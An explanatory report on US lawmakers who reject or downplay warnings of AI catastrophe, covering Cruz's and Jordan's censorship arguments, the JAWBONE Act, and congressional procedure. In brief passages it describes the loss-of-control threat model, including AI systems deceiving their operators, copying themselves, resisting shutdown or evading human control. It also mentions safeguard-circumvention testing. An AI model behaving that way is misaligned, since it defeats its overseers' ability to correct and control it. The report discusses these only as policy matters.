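# Members of Congress who reject warnings of AI catastrophe: their arguments and their influence

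## What the warnings say and how Congress handles them

Since 2023, researchers and executives who build artificial intelligence (AI) have told the US Congress that the technology could one day kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Some members of both parties reject that claim or play it down, for different reasons. Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz have called "AI safety" a cover for speech control and a route to overregulation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has called the warnings overstated. Democrats such as Representative Zoe Lofgren have said that the warnings draw attention away from harms already happening. Several of these members hold offices that give them a say over which AI bills Congress considers, so their opinions can settle what happens to a bill long before anyone votes on it.

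### The warnings

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently deprives it of control over its future. A person can find extinction far-fetched and still worry a good deal about an epidemic that someone engineers with a chatbot's help.

The warnings describe weapons, cyberattack and loss of control as the main routes to catastrophe. One fear is that a model could give terrorists or hostile states the expertise they lack to build weapons. In April 2024, largely for this reason, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the senators' view that such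 models could one day help people develop "biological, chemical, cyber, or nuclear weapons". In a cyberattack, a model that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them could shut down power or water systems. A November letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) lists blackouts, along with war and terrorism, among the dangers that should concern the Senate.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. It is the least intuitive of the warnings, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, explained the reasoning to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. In the testimony that Wasil and Durgin excerpt, he began with a system whose goal includes or implies keeping its own ability to act, which he equated with a survival objective. If the developers also specified the goal slightly wrong,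 and the system were capable enough to exploit the error, the results could be severe and unforeseen. He concluded that waiting for such errors to appear before fixing them could do society great harm, because there may be few chances to get it right. A critic can doubt that AI systems have goals in the relevant sense, that self-preservation follows from those goals, or that developers would fail to notice the problem in time.

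The case for precaution does not require catastrophe to be likely. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity was too high to ignore. To answer him, a critic would have to argue that the odds are negligible or that the precautions' drawbacks outweigh their benefits, not just that catastrophe is improbable. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection is useful for learning what the warnings claim but not for estimating how many people in Washington believe them.

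The best-known form of the claim is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was kept short to open up discussion.

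The sentence is so short that it leaves out how AI would cause extinction, how likely that is, when it might happen and what governments should do about it. People who disagreed about all of that could sign it, and opponents have been able to choose which version of the claim to attack.

The signatories included at least one member of Congress, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree. Congress as a whole was less receptive. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, issued a bipartisan road map for AI legislation after months of briefings with executives and experts. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the road map and its associated material mentioned existential risk once, noting that some participants in one briefing were worried about severe harm and others were more optimistic.

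### Three kinds of skeptic

This report uses "skeptic" for a member who holds any of three positions, though some of these members would object to the word. A member may deny the risk, arguing that AI cannot do what the warnings describe or is far from being able to. A member may accept that catastrophe is possible but think present harms such as discrimination, deepfakes, fraud and lost jobs deserve more of Congress's time. Or a member may accept the risk but oppose the proposed remedy, for example because it gives an agency too much power or slows American companies in a race with China.

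These three positions are worth separating because different evidence bears on each. If a model guided a novice through making a pathogen, that would badly weaken outright denial. It would do less to weaken the view that the risk ranks below other harms, which depends on how bad and how likely each harm is and whether attention to one comes at the expense of another. It would barely affect an objection to a particular bill, because that dispute is about the bill's text, and a member who believes catastrophe is close could still win it.

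Speakers often combine these positions. Roll Call reported that Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told one of Schumer's briefings that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime for it. Neither claim implies the other, since licensing might be a poor tool against a real danger, and someone who dismisses the risk of extinction might still want licenses to prevent fraud. Instead of licensing, IBM preferred to let courts hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause.

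A politician can also move between the positions. Cruz has described AI safety as a pretext. But in September 2026, while objecting to a Democratic safety bill, he said he shared concerns about the warnings and was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Johnson's position is less clear. He has called the warnings overstated, but Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026) reports that he asked for solutions while urging Congress not to rush.

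A member who shifts position in this way may have learned something, or may have retreated to a position that is easier to defend and still results in no new law. It is rarely possible to tell which from the member's words alone. A better test is whether the member drafts an alternative and uses the powers of office to advance it.

### How a bill moves

Those powers begin with committees. When a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker, advised by a nonpartisan parliamentarian, refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and designates one as primary. The Senate usually sends a bill only to the committee responsible for its main subject. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes these steps and the ones that follow.

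No single committee is responsible for AI. Five matter most for the skeptics' influence. The table lists their leaders as of May 2026, taken from the *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

| Committee | Chair | Ranking member | Reach over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz (R-Texas) | Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) | Interstate commerce, technology policy, NIST, the Federal Trade Commission |
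| Senate Judiciary | Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) | Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) | The Justice Department; has a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law |
| House Science | Brian Babin (R-Texas) | Zoe Lofgren (D-California) | Non-defense research, NIST |
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie (R-Kentucky) | Frank Pallone (D-New Jersey) | The Energy and Commerce departments, the Federal Trade Commission |
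| House Judiciary | Jim Jordan (R-Ohio) | Jamie Raskin (D-Maryland) | Courts, intellectual property, oversight of federal agencies |

Senate Commerce and House Science matter largely because they oversee the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration placed the AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced models, and the Trump administration later renamed it. Bills to establish that body permanently in law therefore go through Cruz's committee in the Senate and Lofgren's in the House.

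A committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing, where invited witnesses testify, and which get a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it. The chair normally also picks the text that members will amend. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it without arguing against it or holding a vote, by leaving it off the schedule. But committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and most never get scheduled whatever the chair thinks of them, so the lack of a hearing or markup for an AI bill is, on its own, weak evidence that the chair opposes it.

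The ranking member leads the minority party on the committee and can propose amendments, question witnesses and bargain with the chair, but cannot set the agenda. The two often work closely together. The post matters more when control of the chamber changes, because the ranking member may become chair. In its briefing *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates expects the top Democrat on House Oversight to become the committee's chair in January 2027. Subcommittees can hold hearings and sometimes mark up bills, but only a full committee can report a bill to its chamber.

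Even then, a vote isn't guaranteed. In the House, majority leaders choose which bills reach the floor. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, to set the terms for considering a bill, which can then pass by simple majority. A Speaker who does not want the House to debate an AI bill can usually prevent it.

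Senate leaders have less control, because senators can prolong debate almost without limit. Ending debate requires a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes two session days later, and usually 60 of the 100 senators must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. This process uses up scarce floor time, so the Senate does much of its work by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill without a recorded vote, and the bill passes unless a senator objects.

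The Senate can also use unanimous consent to take a bill out of a committee that has not acted on it. It regularly does this for uncontroversial measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees*, and leaders can check beforehand, through a process called hotlining, whether any senator would object. Many objections therefore never reach the floor. An objection on the floor shows that a bill lacked unanimous support, not that it lacked a majority, and the sponsor can still seek committee action or cloture.

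Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so members tend to accommodate the president early. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" in September 2026, and Speaker Johnson had largely deferred to the White House, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). This makes the skeptics' influence harder to judge, since a bill may stall in the House because of Trump as much as Johnson.

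### The main skeptics

- Ted Cruz, Republican of Texas, has served in the Senate since 2013 and has chaired the Commerce Committee since January 2025.
- Jim Jordan, Republican of Ohio, entered the House in 2007 and has chaired its Judiciary Committee since January 2023.
- Mike Johnson, Republican of Louisiana, entered the House in 2017 and has been Speaker since October 2023.
- Jay Obernolte, Republican of California, entered the House in 2021, led its bipartisan AI task force in 2024 and chairs the Science subcommittee that covers NIST.
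- Zoe Lofgren, Democrat of California, has served in the House since 1995 and has been ranking member of the Science Committee since 2023.
- Ro Khanna, Democrat of California, has represented part of Silicon Valley in the House since 2017 and chairs none of the five committees.

### Dates from 2023 to 2026

- May 16, 2023: Altman testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, in the month's best-known AI hearing, which Salon (2023) linked to wider public worry about jobs.
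- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- September 12, 2023: The same subcommittee takes up a licensing plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The Senate's first AI forum follows the next day, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023).
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI oversight.
- April and May 2024: Romney's group releases its framework, and Schumer his road map.
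- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models.
- January 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- May to July 2025: Congress debates, and drops, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 2025: Cruz publishes an AI policy framework and introduces its first bill, the SANDBOX Act, which BGR's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) describes. On September 18 a House Judiciary subcommittee holds the hearing printed as the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026).
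- September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and technology executives call for more federal oversight. On September 29 Cruz blocks a Senate safety bill.
- October 7, 2026: Cantwell outlines a plan on catastrophic risks and other harms, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).
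- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections.
- November 19, 2026: Senator John Hickenlooper, Democrat of Colorado, asks contenders for majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation.

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Cruz and Jordan will then lose their chairmanships, and Johnson will lose the speakership. The Senate's rules limit the effect of this change. Senator Hickenlooper's office put the Democrats' possible total at 56 seats, four short of the 60 usually needed for cloture, and any senator, including Cruz, will still be able to refuse unanimous consent.

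## The charge that AI safety is a cover for censorship

Ted Cruz and Jim Jordan distrust federal AI safety work partly because they believe officials will use it to control what Americans can say and read. *Censorship's Next Frontier*, an interim report dated December 18, 2024, makes this argument at length. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee wrote it with a subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government, and Jordan chaired both. The argument is about officials' motives and powers, so whether it is right doesn't depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

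### The argument in the House Judiciary report

The staff began with social media. During the pandemic and around the 2020 election, federal officials pressed platforms over lawful posts. Critics use the term jawboning for officials pressing private companies to suppress lawful speech without a formal legal order. The House Judiciary Committee had already issued a staff report on the subject in May 2024. According to the committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), the White House spent months pressing Facebook, Google and Amazon over books, videos and posts, and by the end of 2021 Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in response.

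The staff then argued that the same officials had turned to AI. These officials asked developers to curb "harmful and biased outputs" and to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disadvantage people because of race, sex or similar traits. Bias is fairly easy to define in a lending model, where one can compare who gets a loan, but much harder to define in an answer about immigration. An official who asks for less bias in such an answer may really be asking for different political views.

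On the view that AI safety is a cover for censorship, testing before release would give officials influence over AI models, and whoever defines "safety" could decide what the models may say. A company that expects the government to examine its model has a reason to please the examiners, even if nobody orders it to change anything. It can guess which answers will cause trouble and train the model not to give them. Users may never learn that those answers are missing, whereas someone whose post is deleted by a platform usually notices and can complain.

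The staff saw two threats. The first is that officials will use AI to censor people. Reading millions of posts used to take more workers than any agency could hire, but software that classifies posts automatically removes that limit. The committee objected to National Science Foundation grants for such tools. The second threat is that the AI itself will be censored, so that people who rely on chatbots for information get slanted or incomplete answers. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini system's pictures of people after it drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. This much-discussed case shows that a model can be skewed, but it is little evidence of government pressure, because a company can make that mistake on its own.

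The staff recommended that Congress keep the government out of companies' decisions about algorithms and training data where the stated reason is misinformation or bias. They also wanted Congress to stop funding censorship research, stop working with foreign governments on AI rules that lead to censorship, and avoid needless regulation that gives officials coercive leverage. Congress could follow the first recommendation without affecting tests for weapons risks. The warning about leverage is broader, because any mandatory test gives officials some. Whether it rules out all safety testing depends on what counts as "needless", and people who take the weapons risk seriously will judge that differently from people who don't.

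The social media history shows that officials put heavy pressure on platforms and that at least one company resented it, but whether the pressure amounted to coercion remains contested. In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court threw out a suit over the pressure. The majority found that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the harm they complained of, and it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Jordan in a letter that senior officials had repeatedly pressured his company over COVID posts, including jokes, and that this was wrong. He added that the decisions to remove content had been Meta's own. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) calls some of the premises behind Cruz's later bill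 on the subject "silly and nonsensical", but describes the bill itself as fairly good.

The point about leverage has stronger legal support. In *NRA v. Vullo*, also from 2024, a unanimous Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressured insurers to drop the group because of its views. An official who oversees a company can coerce it without issuing an order. But applying this to AI requires identifying an official who had power over the developers and used it against lawful speech.

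### The letters and document demands

Cruz was making much the same argument before the staff report came out. On September 13, 2024, when he was still ranking member of the Commerce Committee, he wrote to Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. The research organization had advised the White House on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, Cruz described section 4 of the order as a plan to control speech. He alleged that RAND had an outsized role in drafting that section, had close ties to AI companies that stood to gain from the rules, and had earlier helped the administration censor social media.

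RAND did have a role, as Matheny had acknowledged, but its extent was disputed. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, while a RAND spokesperson had described initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was less accurate about RAND's ties to AI companies. He wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, but Matheny had left it in December 2023. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Open Philanthropy, which had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risks, got its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

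As evidence of censorship, Cruz listed two Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation and a 2023 RAND paper about tracking false information in virtual worlds. His best evidence was an April 2024 RAND paper that suggested the government consider "requirements for basic content moderation regimes" for AI platforms. That is a proposal to regulate what AI systems may produce. But the paper appeared nearly six months after Biden signed the order, and it doesn't show what the drafters of section 4 intended. Cruz asked RAND to name the staff involved and list its relevant federal grants and contracts. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he also asked for a list of meetings.

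In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on November 21, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that studies AI policy, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. GovAI was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute, and Cruz pointed out that it had also commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reports that GovAI called itself "strictly independent" and said it would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment.

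The list of activities makes the legal case look stronger than it was. Lobbyists must register under the law only if they act at the request or direction of a foreign principal, or with its money. Cruz showed that GovAI was based in Britain, had mostly foreign directors and collaborated with the British institute on research, but not that the British government had directed or paid for its lobbying. He might have argued that GovAI's small American branch was acting for its British parent, but his letter describes GovAI as a foreign agent's principal and then says that GovAI itself should register. In February 2025 Garland's successor, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under the law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a prosecution over policy research very unlikely.

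The letter matters more for how it defines AI safety. In the text released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz told Garland that when certain technocrats and scholars warn about AI safety, they mean disinformation, biased or unrepresentative output, and harm to the environment. His main citation was the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The report discusses all three, but it also has sections on cyberattacks, the misuse of biology and other dual-use science, and loss of control. Cruz mentioned none of these, so someone who read only the letter would conclude that AI safety was a program for policing opinions. In an earlier letter, also released by the committee, Cruz had called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" meant to justify policing of AI algorithms.

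In the House, Jordan wrote to 16 companies on March 13, 2025, to ask for evidence. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls the demands subpoenas, but MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) and the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describe letters, which have no legal force of their own.

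Jordan asked the 16 companies for communications, both internal and with officials, from January 2020 to January 20, 2025, about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI model's content, inputs or outputs. Engadget pointed out that some of the companies, such as Adobe and Nvidia, do not run speech platforms. The wording is also broad enough to cover an official's request that a company stop its chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen. The size of the request suggests that the committee did not yet have the private messages that would show whether anyone had threatened a developer. Cruz's 2024 letters to RAND and Garland do not supply that evidence either. They describe people who wanted rules, but do not identify any AI company that dropped a lawful answer because an official demanded it.

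Cruz opened another inquiry three weeks later, on April 7, 2025, with a letter to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit that works on data and AI policy (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He suspected it of using federal grants to promote state AI laws and accused it of hiding its past support for Biden's order. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the group had announced two grants in February 2024 as money to advance the order, then retitled the announcement after President Trump rescinded the order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants.

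The new title is awkward for the group, but it is weak evidence of misspent money, since a grantee has an obvious reason to drop the word "equity" once the government starts canceling grants over it. The group had called itself a neutral facilitator of the state lawmakers' network that Cruz complained about, and by then it had announced that it would stop supporting the network because of "misperceptions" about its role. Most of what Cruz quoted from its work concerned discrimination and fairness. Even if his complaint was right, it was about rules on bias and has little bearing on people who want tests for weapons.

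### The JAWBONE Act

In October 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held two hearings titled "Shut Your App". At the first, a journalist and a commentator described what happened to them after they questioned COVID policy and mail-in voting. In his prepared opening statement, Cruz extended the complaint about censorship to AI, saying that the Biden administration had "volun-told" developers to let NIST test their products for misinformation and "harmful" speech. At the second hearing, he questioned Google and Meta.

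Shortly before the hearings, Cruz had published a report on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that contains a more serious version of the argument. Congress created CISA with broad support from both parties to protect national security. Cruz argues that it became a censorship agency, and the report warns lawmakers to remember this when they consider new agencies for AI. This version of the argument does not depend on today's safety advocates lying about their motives. They could be sincere about bioweapons and still create an office that later officials use to restrict speech. A sponsor of a safety bill can respond by writing limits into the agency's mandate, but this answers the objection only to the extent that the limits are effective.

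Cruz's remedy was the JAWBONE Act, which he announced as part of a wider AI framework and introduced in June 2026 with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. The bill would let people sue over officials' attempts to get their posts removed, while current law requires them to show that the government caused the removal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and eight other free-speech groups endorsed it.

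The Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), as introduced, would bar federal officials from coercing a broadcaster, an online platform or an AI provider into changing content. It defines coercion as taking a harmful action, threatening one or implying that one is possible. Courts would consider the tone of a message, whether the official's agency had authority over the company, whether the message was private, and whether the company acted against its own policies. Plaintiffs could win compensation and legal fees but not punitive damages. The bill exempts lawful investigations and enforcement, actions under a warrant, and directions about an agency's own official use of a system. The government would have to prove that an exemption applied. Agencies would also have to use a central portal to log their messages to companies about content.

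The Commerce Committee approved the bill 18–10 on September 16, 2026, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member, supported a remedy for people whom the government had silenced but objected to how the bill treated AI. She argued that the exemption for enforcement would not protect officials who raised AI safety problems, because Congress has set no federal AI standards for them to enforce. She said an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026).

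Cruz disagreed with her reading. He has a point, because a plain request is not coercion and the bill protects only lawful expression. Uranium is also an awkward example, since the Atomic Energy Act already restricts some information about enrichment. But Cantwell's worry applies fairly well to biology. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen is in scientific journals, and anyone may lawfully print it. If an official at an agency with some authority over a developer privately asked it to block such answers, the request would meet several of the conditions that courts are supposed to consider. Under the bill as introduced, the official's sincere belief that the First Amendment did not protect the material would be no defense. The government would normally pay any damages, but a cautious official might still not make the request.

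The portal could cause a similar problem. It would cover messages about an AI provider's policies on what its system may express, except those involving classified information, child sexual abuse material, or anything the bill already exempts. A federal tester's advice on strengthening a model's refusals could therefore be covered. Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the portal and the references to communications with AI providers, but it failed 15–13. Cruz promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI once it left the committee. The version the committee adopted narrowed the enforcement exemption to federal law, where the original had also included state law.

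None of this makes the bill a disguised attack on safety testing. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech, supports it. In the institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), its policy director stresses that officials could still speak, persuade and enforce the law. But a bill against censorship can hinder safety work on weapons if it does not distinguish dangerous instructions from unpopular opinions.

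### Rules about speech and tests for catastrophe

The two kinds of work differ in what the people doing them look for.

| Subject | What testers look for | Bearing on lawful speech |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | Answers that are unfair to a group, or false | Direct, since people disagree politically about what is unfair or false |
| Weapons | Practical help that a user could not easily get elsewhere | Some, since much technical information is legal to publish |
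| Hacking | Whether a model can find flaws in software and exploit them | Slight, since the test is mostly of what a model can do |
| Loss of control | Whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists shutdown | Almost none |

A government could do everything in the lower three rows without taking a position on vaccines or elections. But the Biden administration often grouped all of it under the word "safety", which is the basis for Cruz's charge.

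Section 4 of Biden's order required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by their serious risks to security. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These are catastrophic risks, and none of them concerns opinions. Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The initial threshold for most models was 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any model known at the time had used.

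But the order's definition of red-teaming included a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The order told NIST to write red-teaming guidelines, and companies would then have to report how their models did in tests based on them. The government relied on the Defense Production Act to require these reports, so a developer could have had to report how its model scored on discrimination, as well as on bioweapons, under a law meant for national defense. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report the results of tests the order named, which covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and, much more vaguely, the use of software to "influence real or virtual events".

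Officials also grouped safety risks with concerns about speech elsewhere. NIST's voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, from July 2024, lists information about weapons alongside hateful content, harmful bias and "information integrity". When Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of existential threats at the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, she named misinformation as one of the greatest threats to democracy, a remark that Cruz quoted in his letter to RAND. People who already distrusted the administration had reason to wonder how it would use the power to test for "safety".

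Still, the order required companies to submit reports, and it did not make them change a model's answers or wait for approval before releasing a model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024, but Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 before the rule was final. The argument about leverage therefore rests on what officials might have done with the reports later.

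The AI Safety Institute is a better test of the charge because it examined models before their release. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after they came out. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not license a model, fine a company or block a release. It published results for two models that year, both tested jointly with its British counterpart. The testers measured the skill of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, hacking and software development, and checked how easily users could get around its safeguards. They measured the same three skills in OpenAI's o1 and published those results on December 18, the same day the Judiciary staff's report came out.

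Only the check on safeguards had much to do with what a model would say, and it tested whether the model refused harmful requests, not its political views. Nothing in the published results resembles the misinformation testing that Cruz later described to his committee. The results cannot show what officials said in private, and Jordan was entitled to ask about that. But the results are the best public evidence of what the institute did with its access, and they count against the claim that pre-release testing was a way to police opinions.

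The Trump administration accepted this charge against its predecessor but still wanted a federal office to test models for catastrophic risks, which suggests that such testing can be separated from the work that critics call censorship. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained, much as Cruz had, that people had used national security as a guise for censorship. He kept the institute's tests for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

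### Pressure over "woke" AI

The same administration also took an interest in the output of AI models. In March 2025 NIST removed references to AI safety and fairness from its terms for outside research partners and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In July Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. His AI plan, released that month, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Around the time of Cruz's first jawboning hearing, the renamed center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that included a count of how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. This was a federal test for misinformation, though it covered a foreign company's product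 and the center was warning users, not telling DeepSeek to change the models.

Defenders of the July order can say that a government may choose what it buys and that nobody has to sell to it, which does distinguish the order from a mandatory reporting rule. But large developers generally build their government and public products from the same underlying models, and federal contracts are worth a lot of money. A company could easily decide to adjust a model for everyone to avoid a dispute over whether it is neutral. The Judiciary staff described the same mechanism in December 2024, but with political pressure in the opposite direction.

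Cruz has criticized the Trump administration over speech. When Brendan Carr, the Trump-appointed chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened the licenses of stations that aired the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, Cruz called it "dangerous as hell" and compared it to a mobster's shakedown, in remarks quoted in AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*. He also warned that conservatives would suffer once Democrats had the same power. His bill would bind officials of any administration, including Trump's, so his interest in jawboning is hard to dismiss as purely partisan.

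On "woke" AI his record is weaker. In October 2025 he accused Biden's officials of controlling what AI tells people and said the effort continued "with laws in California, Colorado, and New York", but he did not mention the order that Trump had signed less than three months earlier. Jordan's document demands covered only the period up to the day Biden left office. Jordan made them before the July order, so he can't be faulted for leaving it out, but they also could not turn up anything that the new administration asked of AI companies. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, did object, writing to the heads of leading AI companies that July to urge them to resist Trump's demands.

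Markey was also one of the three Democrats who voted for the JAWBONE Act. The bill as introduced exempts directions about an agency's own official use of an AI system, so it would probably not affect most of the July order. An official would have a much harder time claiming that exemption if they threatened to cancel a developer's contract unless the developer changed the chatbot it offers the public.

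## The case for light regulation and speed against China

Unlike his complaint about censorship, Cruz's other main objection to AI safety rules does not depend on officials acting in bad faith. He thinks that rules written out of fear slow American companies, that China gains from the delay, and that a Chinese lead in AI would be more dangerous than the risks the rules address. Most of his AI proposals follow from this reasoning, including the SANDBOX Act and the attempt to freeze state AI laws.

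### The lesson of the early internet

Cruz made this argument in a September 2023 statement for a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing. In the 1990s, he wrote, both parties deliberately kept the government from intervening heavily in the internet, and the United States now has the world's most successful internet companies. He called Europe's early regulation a mistake and feared that Washington was about to copy it because of "Terminator-style fearmongering" about AI, which he described as "computer code developed by humans" and "not a murderous robot".

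Cruz conceded that AI carried some risks. He objected most to proposals to license developers, create a new agency to police computer code, and require assessments before anyone could use an AI system, like the environmental reviews that can delay a highway for years. Licenses and advance assessments make developers show that a product is safe before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Cruz wanted proof of danger to come first. He said that existing laws, such as the Civil Rights Act, already applied to many uses of AI, and that Congress should enforce them and "pause before we regulate". This approach, known as light-touch regulation, relies on existing law and voluntary standards, with new rules only for specific proven problems.

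He also said that people had adapted after each of the earlier panics over automobiles, typewriters, recorded sound and weaving machines. Automobiles are an odd example, because Americans adapted to them partly through driving licenses, traffic laws and federal safety standards.

In March 2024, Cruz and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, described the precedent in more detail in *Biden and AI* (Cruz and Gramm, 2024). They praised a 1997 Clinton administration framework that told officials to let the private sector lead and to avoid "undue restrictions" on electronic commerce. They contrasted it with President Biden's executive order, and objected especially to his use of an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to demand information from developers indefinitely.

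In May 2025 Cruz opened a hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI and three other executives by saying that the country faced a "fork in the road" between American freedom and European control. According to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman*, he said that the American and European economies were once almost the same size, and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger because of technology and shale drilling. He also said that European companies get 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups, about a tenth of what American companies get. He opposed even voluntary guidance from agencies, calling it a wolf in sheep's clothing.

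After the hearing, Ted Cruz told Fox Business (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*) that all four witnesses had agreed that European-style regulation would be disastrous. The witnesses know the industry well, but they also run companies that such rules would bind. A witness asked about "heavy-handed" regulation also has little opportunity to defend a narrow test for weapons risks.

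### How far the comparison holds

American policy toward the early internet was less hands-off than Cruz suggests. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that the government brought an antitrust case against Microsoft, and that Congress passed a children's privacy law and a copyright law for the digital age. Still, Congress gave online platforms a broad shield from lawsuits over what their users post, and temporarily barred some state taxes on internet access and online sales. Cruz told the May 2025 hearing that the tax moratorium was for ten years, the length he wanted for the one on AI. Congress first set it at three years and later extended it. The moratorium covered only taxes, so states could still protect consumers online.

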